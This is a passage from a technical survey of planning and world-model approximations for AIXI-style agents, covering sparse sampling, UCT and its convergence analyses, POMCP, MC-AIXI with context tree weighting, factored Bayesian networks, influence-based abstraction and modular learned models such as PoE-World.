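In the expectimax recursion, the maximum is inside the average. If the agent will know whether the morning is warm or cold before it acts, it has to find the best action for each case and then average the two results. It can't pick the best action in each simulated future after seeing how that future ends. A gambler who simulated coin tosses and made each call after seeing the coin land would conclude that she could win every bet. Each later choice needs its own estimate, based only on what the agent will know when it makes that choice.

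### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives a simple method with a guarantee. The method needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. A state is everything about the present situation that affects the future, so a whole history can serve as one. The reward is the utility of a single step.

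To estimate the value of a state *s* with *h* steps to go, the algorithm tries each of the *k* available actions *C* times in the simulator. It estimates the value of every resulting state in the same way, with *h* − 1 steps to go. For each action, it averages the *C* values, discounts the average and adds the reward. The largest result is its estimate for *s*:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i)$$

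$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_0(s) = 0$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward and *s*₁ to *s_C* are the sampled next states. The agent takes the action with the largest estimate at the top of the tree, observes the actual next state, and builds a new tree from it.

With 5 actions, 10 samples per action and a depth of 6, sparse sampling makes 50 simulator calls from the present state, 50 from each of the 50 states it reaches, and so on. The total is 50 + 50² + … + 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ calls. At a million calls a second, one decision takes almost four and a half hours. The total is the same whether the world has a hundred states or 10⁶⁰, because it doesn't depend on the number of states. If each action could lead to a million different observations, the exact tree would have about 10⁴⁰ paths. Sparse sampling needs far fewer calls than that, but each extra step of depth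 still multiplies the number by about 50.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states because the agent only has to estimate the average of one number over the possible next states, not the probability of each one. The size of the population doesn't matter in the opinion poll for the same reason.

Errors also build up less than one might expect. At each node, the average over *C* samples differs from the true average, and the values being averaged are themselves estimates. Let λ be a limit on the first error and α_n a limit on the total error with *n* steps to go. Then

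$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n)$$

Discounting shrinks the error from lower levels at each step up the tree. With γ = 0.9, the sampling errors from all levels add up to at most 9λ at the top. The only other error comes from ignoring everything beyond depth *H*, and it shrinks as γ^*H*.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for any permitted loss ε, there are values of *C* and *H* for which the agent's policy, starting from any state, is worth at most ε less than the best policy. Those values depend on ε, the discount factor, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. For 5 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a permitted loss of 1, a tenth of the largest possible total, their formulas give a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action at every node, or roughly 10⁹⁰⁵ simulator calls. The exact tree would be smaller unless an action could lead to more than 57 billion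 different observations. The feasible settings in the example above, 10 samples and a depth of 6, are far below what the theorem requires.

A better algorithm could reduce these numbers but not remove the exponential dependence on the horizon. Kearns and colleagues showed this with a tree of two-way choices in which only one randomly chosen leaf has a reward. An algorithm that can only query the simulator has no information about where the reward is, so it needs on the order of 2^*H* calls to find it. Actions in this tree are deterministic, so the difficulty comes entirely from the maximum over actions. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, called trading dependence on the size of the state space for exponential dependence on the horizon "an important, yet harsh, tradeoff".

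The agent can reduce the computation in several ways. It can draw fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. Kearns and colleagues found that one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. The agent can also merge nodes that represent the same state, and it can use a rough estimate of the value at the bottom of the tree instead of zero, which later programs did with great success.

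### UCT

Sparse sampling samples hopeless actions as often as promising ones. Ignoring half the actions at every level would shrink a tree of depth *D* by a factor of 2^*D*. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) used this observation to motivate UCT, which became the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search.

UCT treats each choice in the tree as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine, but has to try the others often enough to know which one that is. UCT gives each action a score and tries the action with the highest:

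$$\text{score}(a) = \bar X_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_a}}$$

Here *X̄_a* is the average payoff from action *a* so far, *s_a* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *t* is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often. In an ordinary bandit problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound implies that an action's true average exceeds its score with probability at most 1/*t*⁴. Inside a tree, payoffs change as the search learns, so Kocsis and Szepesvári allow a larger constant in the bonus.

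For example, after 100 visits, one action might average 0.70 over 80 tries and another 0.50 over 20. With their bonuses, they score 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so UCT tries the second action next. Each further try shrinks that action's bonus, so if its average stays at 0.50, the search soon returns to the first.

The tree starts as a single node for the present state. Each simulation begins there and moves down, choosing actions by their scores and drawing their results from the simulator. When it reaches a state not yet in the tree, it adds a node for that state and simulates the rest of the future with a simple policy, often random actions. It then updates the running average at every node it passed through with the total payoff. The tree grows deepest where the results look best, and the agent can stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far.

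UCT updates these values by averaging simulation results, without computing a maximum. The average at a node approaches the maximum as the search chooses the best action more and more often. In the gardener's case, the search soon opens the cold frame in almost every simulation that reaches a warm morning and keeps it shut in almost every one that reaches a cold morning. The average for each kind of morning therefore approaches 1, and the value of accepting the offer rises from about 0.5 towards 1.

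Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player game trees, some with two moves per turn and a depth of 20, others with eight moves per turn and a depth of 8. Plain Monte Carlo, which chose every move at random, levelled off at a significant rate of wrong moves however long it ran. UCT's error rate fell towards zero after it had examined about as many positions as alpha-beta, a standard exact method for games. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves, which is much slower than the number of leaves itself but still exponential in depth.

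The bandit rule may not be the right one for planning. Unlike a gambler, who pays for every bad play, a planner loses only computing time on a bad simulation, and what matters is the action it finally takes. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of tree search for an agent that plans one decision at a time.

### Convergence and how long it can take

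Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out that the proof is incomplete. The payoffs at a node high in the tree depend on one another, because the search is still learning which choices to make below it. The proof used a result that requires a form of independence these payoffs lack. The proof also needed large deviations from the expected payoff to be exponentially rare, and earlier work had shown that this fails even for an ordinary bandit problem.

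Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by replacing the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to *t*^(1/4)/*s*^(1/2), which grows faster with the number of visits. They proved that, after *n* simulations of depth *H*, the expected estimate differs from the true value by at most

$$\gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where ε₀ is the largest error in the estimates at the bottom of the tree. The proof covers only environments in which each action has a single possible next state, as in Go or chess. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) gives a guarantee for random transitions, using an average that can give more weight to high values. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the analysis of Shah and colleagues itself to random transitions. In 2026, *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte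 Carlo Tree Search* (2026) added guarantees for continuous problems, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapted the approach to agents that maximise a risk-adjusted value rather than a plain average.

A search can converge in the limit and still take too long to be useful. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a case in which UCT takes extremely long to find the best action. In their example with a depth of 20, the agent can stop at the first node for a reward of 0.95 or continue. At the second node it can stop for 0.90, at the third for 0.85, and so on. At the last node, stopping gives 0 and continuing gives 1. The best policy is therefore to continue every time, but until the search has found the 1, continuing always looks worse than stopping. The search goes deeper only when the exploration bonus outweighs the difference, and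 this has to happen at every level.

With the logarithmic bonus, a node can receive *n* visits only if the node above it has at least e^(*n*/2*D*²), so the wait grows as nested exponentials as the tree gets deeper. Coquelin and Munos also tried a larger bonus, √(√*t*/*s*), which reduces the requirement to *n*²/*D*⁴. They calculated from this that a tree of depth 20 needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ simulations. That figure doesn't follow, because they let the power of *D* grow too slowly when they applied the inequality repeatedly. The inequality requires the node above to have more visits than the node itself only when the node has more than *D*⁴ = 160,000 visits. However, applying the selection rule itself at each level still gives more than 10⁶⁰ simulations.

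Apart from constants, this larger bonus is the one Shah and colleagues later used in their repair, since √(√*t*/*s*) equals *t*^(1/4)/*s*^(1/2). So the repair proves convergence but doesn't rule out very long waits, and the constant hidden in the *O*(*n*^(−1/2)) term can be enormous. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer bonus that is much larger near the top of the tree. It avoids the worst delays, but the search then tries both actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one is plainly better.

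The example is artificial, and few real problems give steadily smaller rewards for each step towards the best outcome. But an agent that must give up a lot now for a much better result many steps later faces a milder form of the same problem. If the search stops before finding that result, the agent's estimates won't account for it.

### Planning with hidden states

UCT assumes that the agent knows what state it is in. The gardener may not, because her plant's leaves could be drooping from thirst or from root rot, which more water would make worse. She can plan over histories instead of states, but she then needs the probability of each next observation given everything she has seen, which can take a lot of computation.

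David Silver and Joel Veness's POMCP algorithm, from 2010, avoids that calculation. It keeps a collection of possible hidden states, called particles, that are consistent with the history so far. Each simulation draws one particle and treats it as the real state. In some simulations the gardener's plant has root rot, and in others it is only thirsty. But the nodes of the search tree represent histories, so the simulated gardener sees only the plant's leaves and must choose the same way in both cases until an observation distinguishes them. After the agent acts and observes the result in the real world, the algorithm keeps the particles from simulations that had the same action and observation.

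Sampling particles in this way replaces a sum over hidden states like the one in Hibbard's utility function. The method fails when something happens that no particle predicted, because the agent then has no particles left and must find new ones. The method's proof of convergence assumes that the particles represent the true probabilities. The proof also relies on the original UCT result, so it has the same gap as that result.

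### MC-AIXI

In POMCP, someone has to supply the simulator. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that Veness and colleagues built, also learns its own.

The planning half, ρUCT, builds its tree over histories and uses the agent's learned model as the simulator. The model conditions on each simulated observation before predicting the next one. An informative action can therefore score well if what the agent learns from it leads to more reward within the planning horizon.

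The learning half uses context tree weighting, a method originally designed for predicting sequences of bits. It starts from prediction suffix trees, which are sets of rules for predicting the next bit from the most recent ones. A small tree might have one rule for histories ending in 1, another for those ending in 10 and a third for those ending in 00. Each rule estimates its probability by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed its context so far, the probability of a one is

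$$\frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}$$

After three zeros and a single one, for instance, the estimate is 1.5/5 = 0.3.

Nobody knows in advance which tree fits the environment, so the agent averages over all of them and gives simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with programs. There are 26 possible trees with a depth of up to 3, 458,330 with a depth of up to 5, and about 10¹⁸¹ with a depth of up to 10. MC-AIXI used depths of up to 96. Context tree weighting computes the average exactly without listing the trees. For each context *n*, it stores a weighted probability of the bits that have followed that context:

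$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{count}}^{n} + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

The first term is the probability from the counting rule if earlier bits don't matter. The second term covers the case where they do, and is the product of the results for the two longer contexts. At the greatest depth, only the counting rule applies. A new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent history, one at each depth, so the work per new bit grows in proportion to the depth.

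An observation usually has several bits, and the agent keeps a separate context tree for each. In noughts and crosses, the 18 observation bits and 3 reward bits need 21 trees. Each tree can also use the bits already predicted for the same step.

Veness and colleagues proved that the model's value estimates for any fixed policy converge to the true values if the environment's rules are fixed and depend only on a limited stretch of recent history. They also argued that the agent's long-run average reward approaches the best possible if no mistake is permanent. They acknowledged that this argument isn't completely rigorous, and they cited Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof for the half about planning.

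They tested the agent on eight small problems:

- a corridor of four cells that all look the same
- a maze in which a mouse looking for cheese sees only the walls next to it
- Tiger, in which the agent can listen before opening one of two doors, with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other
- Extended Tiger, in which the agent starts seated and must stand before opening a door, but hears the tiger only while seated
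- a 4 × 4 grid of identical cells
- noughts and crosses against a random opponent
- rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it
- Kuhn poker, which has three cards, against an opponent with an optimal strategy

The agent started each problem without knowing the rules. While learning, it took many random actions and ran 500 simulations to choose each of the others. Veness and colleagues then turned off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. To find out how much the tree contributed, they also ran the same learned model with a simpler planner, which simulated each immediate action followed by random ones. Both planners had the same horizon and number of simulations.

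| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Score with tree search | Score with random later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
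| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With these budgets, the agent performed optimally or close to it. It also matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could be compared, though Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed.

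The tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. There, standing up is worthwhile if the agent then opens the right door, but a simulated agent that acts at random after standing will often open the wrong one and lose 100. Simulating later choices as random is the same error that made the gardener refuse the cold frame. The agent loses 1 each time it listens, so a score of −0.97 is about what it would get by listening almost all the time. On six of the other problems, the two planners scored within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the modest test problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

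The agent also played a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which it could detect only nearby walls, food it could smell or see, and ghosts in a direct line. It planned four steps ahead. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and more simulations. But it never learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, so it is unclear how much the agent could still improve.

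Veness and colleagues name two main limitations of MC-AIXI. Its model predicts poorly when the next observation doesn't depend in a simple way on recent bits, and they considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent also can't plan far enough ahead to work out when exploring is worthwhile. In theory an ideal Bayesian agent explores exactly as much as it should, but MC-AIXI needed random actions to learn. Random exploration is harmless in a maze but can do harm where mistakes are permanent. Their argument for good long-run behaviour excludes such environments.

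MC-AIXI's model also contains nothing for Hibbard's utility function to refer to. The model can predict a reward signal, but it consists only of contexts and counts of bits, none of which represent the tiger or the gold.

### Learned models and learned values

Later AIXI approximations have mostly enlarged the class of models. Veness and colleagues had suggested replacing recent bits with more general yes-or-no questions about the history. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng did this in 2022, using logical statements to reduce a complicated history to a simpler state. They applied the agent to controlling an epidemic on a network of contacts. This approach allows richer models, but someone must still choose a suitable set of statements for the agent to select from.

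A more influential line of work improved the estimates at the bottom of the search tree. Simulations that finish with random actions are a poor guide to what a competent agent would achieve. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a predictor on the actions their search chose and used it to finish the simulations, which improved results in the cheese maze. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, did something similar on a much larger scale. It used a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, ran a tree search guided by both, and trained the network on the results.

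The bound from Shah and colleagues helps explain why this works. With enough simulations, a search of depth *H* reduces the largest error in the learned values to γ^*H* times its previous size. One search may remove little of the error, only about 6% when γ = 0.99 and *H* = 6, but the gains accumulate if the agent learns from the improved values and searches again. Shah and colleagues proved that a simple version of this loop reaches any desired accuracy ε, provided that actions have deterministic results and similar states have similar values.

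The number of samples in their proof grows as ε^(−(*d*+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of quantities needed to describe a state. For a state described by 10 numbers, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. They also showed that no method can do much better in general, because the number of samples must grow at least as fast as ε^(−(*d*+2)). Learning therefore lets an agent plan over long horizons without an enormous tree, but in the worst case the number of samples again depends heavily on the size of the state space. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero succeed because their networks find regularities that the theorem doesn't assume.

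DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, but its successor MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned a model and used it to search. DeepMind trained the model to predict only the rewards, values and promising moves that the search uses, so its internal states don't have to correspond to anything on the board. This avoids modeling irrelevant detail, but it makes Hibbard's approach harder, because designers can't define utility over people or objects that the model isn't trained to represent.

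Dreamer, whose third version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model but usually doesn't search when it acts. It trains a policy in advance on futures sampled from the model, and this was enough for it to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Training in advance means each decision takes little computation, though a search can concentrate on the situation at hand.

Both approaches inherit the learned model's errors, which the guarantees for sparse sampling and tree search don't cover. Because a planner tends to favour futures that its model overrates, searching deeper can make the agent's choice worse.

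## Dividing a world model into interacting modules

Sampling and tree search let an agent consider fewer futures, but the agent still needs a world model to generate them. When the world has many parts, a single table of its probabilities is too large to store or learn. Hibbard's second remedy is to divide the model into linked modules. He leaves open where to divide it and how much accuracy the agent loses as a result. Researchers in probabilistic reasoning have worked on both questions since the 1990s.

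### Factored models

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of an administrator who looks after a ring of computers. Each computer is either up or down. Its chance of being up at the next step depends on its own present state, the state of the computer before it in the ring, and whether the administrator reboots it. A reboot always works, but the administrator can reboot only one computer per step. For the others, the chances are:

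| This computer now | Previous computer now | Chance that this computer is up next |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.95 |
| up | down | 0.475 |
| down | up | 0.0475 |
| down | down | 0.0238 |

A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies. One column contains the variables as they are now and a second column contains the same variables at the next step. An arrow runs from each present variable to every next-step variable that it directly affects. Each next-step variable has a small table like the one above, which covers only the variables with arrows to it. To get the probability of a complete next state, one multiplies the relevant entries:

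$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_i P(x'_i \mid u_i, a)$$

Here *x* is the present state, *a* is the action, *x′* is the next state, and *u_i* stands for the present values of the variables with arrows to variable *i*. A world model written as a product of this kind is called a factored model.

Dividing a world model into modules can make it much smaller. A world with 20 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ states, about a million. A single table needs an entry for every pair of present and next states, or 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) entries for each action. But if each variable's next value depends on only three present variables, its own table needs one probability for each of their 2³ = 8 combinations, and the 20 tables contain 160 numbers in all. The agent can also learn those numbers from far less experience, because each of the eight combinations comes up often, whereas most of the million states never occur.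 The agent simulates one step by drawing each variable's next value once from that variable's table.

### Correlations that build up over time

A factored model is small, but an agent's beliefs about the state of the world may still take a lot of space to represent. Suppose the administrator knows that every computer is up and then leaves the building. One step later, each computer has a 5% chance of being down, independently of the others. At the second step their states are no longer independent, because whether the first computer was up at step one affects both its own state and the second computer's state at step two. The second computer has about a 90% chance of being up at step two if the first is up, but only about a 72% chance if the first is down.

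With each further step, the correlations spread to more of the ring. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (1998), Boyen and Koller describe a small network with few links in which every variable is correlated with every other by the third time step. Observations speed this up, because two variables that affect the same sensor become correlated as soon as the agent reads it. For example, if an alarm goes off and there was no fire, a burglary becomes more likely. Boyen and Koller conclude that an exact belief about a whole system soon becomes impossible to divide unless the system's parts are completely independent. For 20 computers, the administrator would have to track about a million probabilities after all.

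Boyen and Koller's solution is to let the modules interact at every step and then discard the correlations between them. The agent starts with a separate belief about each module. It predicts the next step using the full factored model, including the links between modules, and updates the prediction with its new observation. It then derives a separate belief about each module from the result, and treats the modules as independent again when it predicts the following step.

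Discarding information at every step could make the error grow until the beliefs are worthless. Boyen and Koller proved that this doesn't happen if the world is random enough. They measure the error of an approximate belief *p̂* by its relative entropy from the correct belief *p*:

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{\hat p(s)}$$

This is zero when the two beliefs agree, and grows as *p̂* gives less probability to states that are in fact likely. The randomness of the world is measured by its mixing rate, μ. For any two present states *s* and *t*, one adds up the probability that their predictions for the next state have in common, and μ is the smallest such overlap:

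$$\mu = \min_{s,\,t} \sum_{j} \min\bigl[P(j \mid s),\, P(j \mid t)\bigr]$$

For example, the gardener's unwatered plant will be firm tomorrow with probability 0.75 if it is firm today and 0.10 if it is drooping. The two predictions overlap by 0.10 on firm and 0.25 on drooping, so μ is 0.35. If she waters the plant, μ is 0.55.

Boyen and Koller proved that one step of the process multiplies the error by at most 1 − μ. Someone who was wrong about today's leaves is less wrong about tomorrow's, because part of what happens tomorrow would have happened either way. New observations don't increase the error on average. If each round of discarding correlations adds at most ε, the expected error can therefore never exceed

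$$\varepsilon + (1-\mu)\varepsilon + (1-\mu)^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}$$

With ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.35, the error stays below 0.03 however long the process runs.

The guarantee requires μ to be greater than zero. If two present states can never lead to the same next state, μ is zero and an error may last forever. An agent that is wrong about whether a buried pipe is lead or copper won't become less wrong merely because time passes. The bound is also an average over likely observations, and Boyen and Koller note that the error may be large after a very unlikely sequence of them.

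The mixing rate μ of a system with many parts can be tiny even if each part is very random. For example, if 20 independent switches each flip with a probability of 5% per step, each switch has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the rate for all 20 together is at most about one ten-millionth. This is because a state with every switch on and a state with every switch off rarely lead to the same next state. Boyen and Koller found that the rate for the whole system rises back to 0.1 if the agent's approximate belief treats the switches as independent, however correlated they are in the correct belief.

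Links between modules reduce this rate. If each module depends on at most *r* modules and influences at most *q*, the guaranteed rate is (μ/*r*)^*q*. With μ = 0.1, it is 0.0025 when *r* and *q* are both 2 and about 0.00004 when they are both 3. Outgoing links reduce the rate more than incoming ones because a module that affects many others leaves traces of its past state in all of them.

To test the method, Boyen and Koller used a model of freeway traffic with 10 variables that form two weakly linked groups of five. They compared three ways of dividing it:

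| Grouping | Average error | Speed compared with exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, following the weak links | 0.0006 | 15 times faster |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, dividing the two groups further | 0.015 | 20 times faster |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 20 times faster |

The grouping that ignored the structure had more than 200 times the error of the best one and was only slightly faster. In a second test, splitting a model of a water purification plant into three modules gave a 31-fold speed-up with an average error of 0.006. When Boyen and Koller let neighbouring modules share some variables, the error fell to 0.0015 and the speed-up fell to 13-fold.

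The measured errors were far smaller than the theorem's upper bound. For the 5 + 5 grouping, the guaranteed rate is 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound allows an error 25 million times as large as ε. An agent could use the theory to compare possible boundaries, but it would have to measure the actual error by experiment. That requires a system small enough for the exact calculation.

### Values that don't divide

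An agent also has to choose actions, and the value of a state may not divide into modules even when the world and the rewards do. Suppose an administrator looks after two computers that each earn 1 per step while they are up. Neither fails by itself, and one that is down stays down until she reboots it. If one computer is down, she loses 1 before it is up again. If both are down, she loses 2 in the first step and, because she can reboot only one at a time, another 1 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 2.9. A value function that added the losses from each computer being down alone would give 2.

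Guestrin and colleagues, citing a 1999 result by Koller and Ronald Parr, warn that even a trivial factored model need not have a value function with the same structure. In the worst case, the agent would again need a separate value for each of the million states of a 20-variable world. Koller and Parr suggested using an approximate value function that does divide:

$$\hat V(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)$$

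Each *h_j* depends on only a few variables, and the agent adjusts the weights *w_j* to make the sum as accurate as possible. The ring of computers could have one *h_j* for each computer, equal to 1 if the computer is up and 0 if it is down.

Guestrin and colleagues devised two algorithms that find the weights without listing the states, and tested them on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. They also showed that if their policy-improving algorithm converges to a policy, that policy is worth at most 2γβ/(1 − γ) less than the best one, where β is the largest difference, over all states, between *V̂* and the present reward plus the discounted average of *V̂* at the next step. This bound is 18β when γ = 0.9 and 198β when γ = 0.99. The algorithm calculates β as it runs, so the agent can find out afterwards how good its approximation was, but it has no useful guarantee in advance. Someone also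 has to choose the functions *h_j*, and a poor choice makes β large whatever the weights.

### Modelling one part and predicting the influence of the rest

An agent that cares directly about only a small part of the world can go further and leave out most of the other modules. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover crossing a planet to reach a target. The rover receives a penalty whenever it fails to move forward, which happens less often when a satellite has sent it a route plan. The satellite's decisions depend on its battery and perhaps on the needs of other rovers, but the rover only needs to know how likely it is to have a plan at the next step.

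Influence-based abstraction makes this precise. The rover's local model contains its position and whether it has a plan, because these directly affect its rewards and observations. The satellite's action is the influence source, the only outside variable that directly affects the local ones. The rover can't see the satellite's battery, but the record of when plans arrived contains information about it. So it predicts the satellite's action *y* from that record, *d*, and averages over the possibilities:

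$$P(x' \mid x, d, a) = \sum_y I(y \mid d)\, P(x' \mid x, y, a)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the current and next local states, and *I*(*y* | *d*) is the predicted influence. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) showed in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* that an agent using the exact influence loses no value by leaving out the rest of the world. Hibbard's model of a conversation with one person could work the same way, with everything else in that person's life represented only by its influence on the conversation.

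The difficulty moves into *I*. After 20 steps there are about a million possible records of when plans arrived, and the exact influence requires a prediction for each of them. Congeduti and colleagues therefore train a neural network to make approximate predictions, *Î*. They proved that if the agent then plans perfectly in the resulting local model for *h* steps, its value loss is at most

$$2h^2 R_{\max}\, \max_{d} \sum_y \bigl|I(y \mid d) - \hat I(y \mid d)\bigr|$$

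where *R*_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty. Suppose the rover never misjudges the chance of receiving a plan by more than 0.01. The sum is then at most 0.02, since the chance of receiving no plan is wrong by the same amount. Over 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 4, when the best and worst possible totals differ by 20. Over 50 steps the bound is 100, which is the whole range of possible totals, so it says nothing.

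The bound is cautious because taking the maximum assumes that the agent makes its worst prediction at every step. Computing the maximum would also require checking every possible record. Training a network reduces the average error, which hardly changes when a prediction is badly wrong for a rare record. Even so, in tests on three problems, involving the rover, a set of four traffic lights, and two firefighters with three houses between them, the agent's results improved as the average error fell during training. In the rover problem, the results were close to optimal after six passes through the training data.

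The other agents' policies stayed fixed in these tests. If the satellite's operators changed their policy, the rover's predictions would be wrong until it learned new ones. The training data came from a rover that acted at random, so a rover that plans may produce records that the network rarely saw during training.

### Combining modules with sampling

A smaller model runs faster, so an agent can draw more samples from it in the same time. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) combined a local model and a learned influence predictor with POMCP, a tree search for agents that can't see the whole state. The first test was a game in which players sit in a circle with one chair between each pair of neighbours. At every step, each player reaches for the chair on the left or the right, and gets it only if the neighbour on that side doesn't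 reach for it too. Only the two neighbours' choices directly affect a player, so the local simulator predicts those and leaves out everyone else.

He and colleagues trained the predictor on 1,000 games from the full simulator and then ran 1,000 simulations per decision in games with 5 to 129 players. The agent did as well with the local simulator as with the full one, and it decided much faster when there were many players. When the local simulator chose the neighbours' actions at random instead of predicting them, the agent did significantly worse. In a more complex environment with a limit on planning time, the agent did better with the local simulator, even though it was less accurate than the full one.

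This is because the agent accepts some model error in return for less sampling error. Suppose a full simulator produces 100 futures per second and a local one produces 10,000, but the local one's estimates are off by 0.02 however long it runs. If the standard deviation of a single future is 0.6, as in the gardener's example, then after one second the full simulator has a typical error of 0.06 and the local one about 0.021. The full simulator becomes more accurate after about nine seconds, so the local one is better only if the agent has to decide sooner than that. After an hour, the full simulator's error is 0.001 and the local one's is still 0.02.

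Modules can also reduce sampling error without adding any model error. In Rao-Blackwellised sampling, which gets its name from the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, the agent draws some variables at random and sums over the others exactly. This works when the remaining sum is easy once the agent knows the sampled variables. If *U* stands for the sampled variables and *G* for the quantity to average, then

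$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[G \mid U]\bigr) + E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid U)\bigr]$$

The exact sum removes the second term, which is never negative, so the estimate can't become less precise. For instance, the gardener could draw only tomorrow's leaves at random and calculate the average for the day after. Each draw would then return 1.72 if the leaves are firm tomorrow and 0.56 if they droop. The mean is still 1.43, but the variance falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so she needs about 30% fewer simulations. Each simulation takes more work, however, so the method only helps if the extra work is small.

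The savings are much larger in systems with many hidden variables. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2005) notes that ordinary particle filters, which fill in every hidden variable at random, tend to perform poorly when there are many of them. In *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2000), Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues filled in only some of the variables at random and calculated probabilities for the rest exactly. They tested this on a robot that has to map a building while working out where it is. Mapping would be fairly easy if the robot knew its path, so each particle contains one randomly drawn path and a probability for every feature of the map, calculated exactly for that path. They report more accurate estimates than ordinary particle filters give.

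A third combination, factored particle filtering, keeps a separate set of samples for each module. A thousand samples from each of two modules can be paired in a million ways, which covers far more joint states than a thousand samples of the whole model. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) describes this method as a way around two problems: particle filters need many samples, and Boyen and Koller's exact calculations are feasible only for small modules. But pairing samples freely treats the modules as independent, which reintroduces model error.

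### Learned modular models

In most of this work, people wrote the modules by hand. Recent systems use language models to write them as short computer programs. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, apply this to Atari games. A language model looks at short stretches of play and writes hundreds of small programs, each stating one rule, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system turns each program into a probability distribution and multiplies them:

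$$p(o \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o \mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

Here *o* is the next observation, *h* is the history including the latest action, *p_i* is the prediction of program *i*, and θ_i is a weight that the system fits to the recorded play. A program that does not predict some feature gives every value of it the same probability, so it has no effect on the combined prediction for that feature. If one program gives a 0.9 chance that the player moves down and another gives 0.8, both with a weight of 1, the combined chance is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. The system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero, which removes many of the language model's mistakes.

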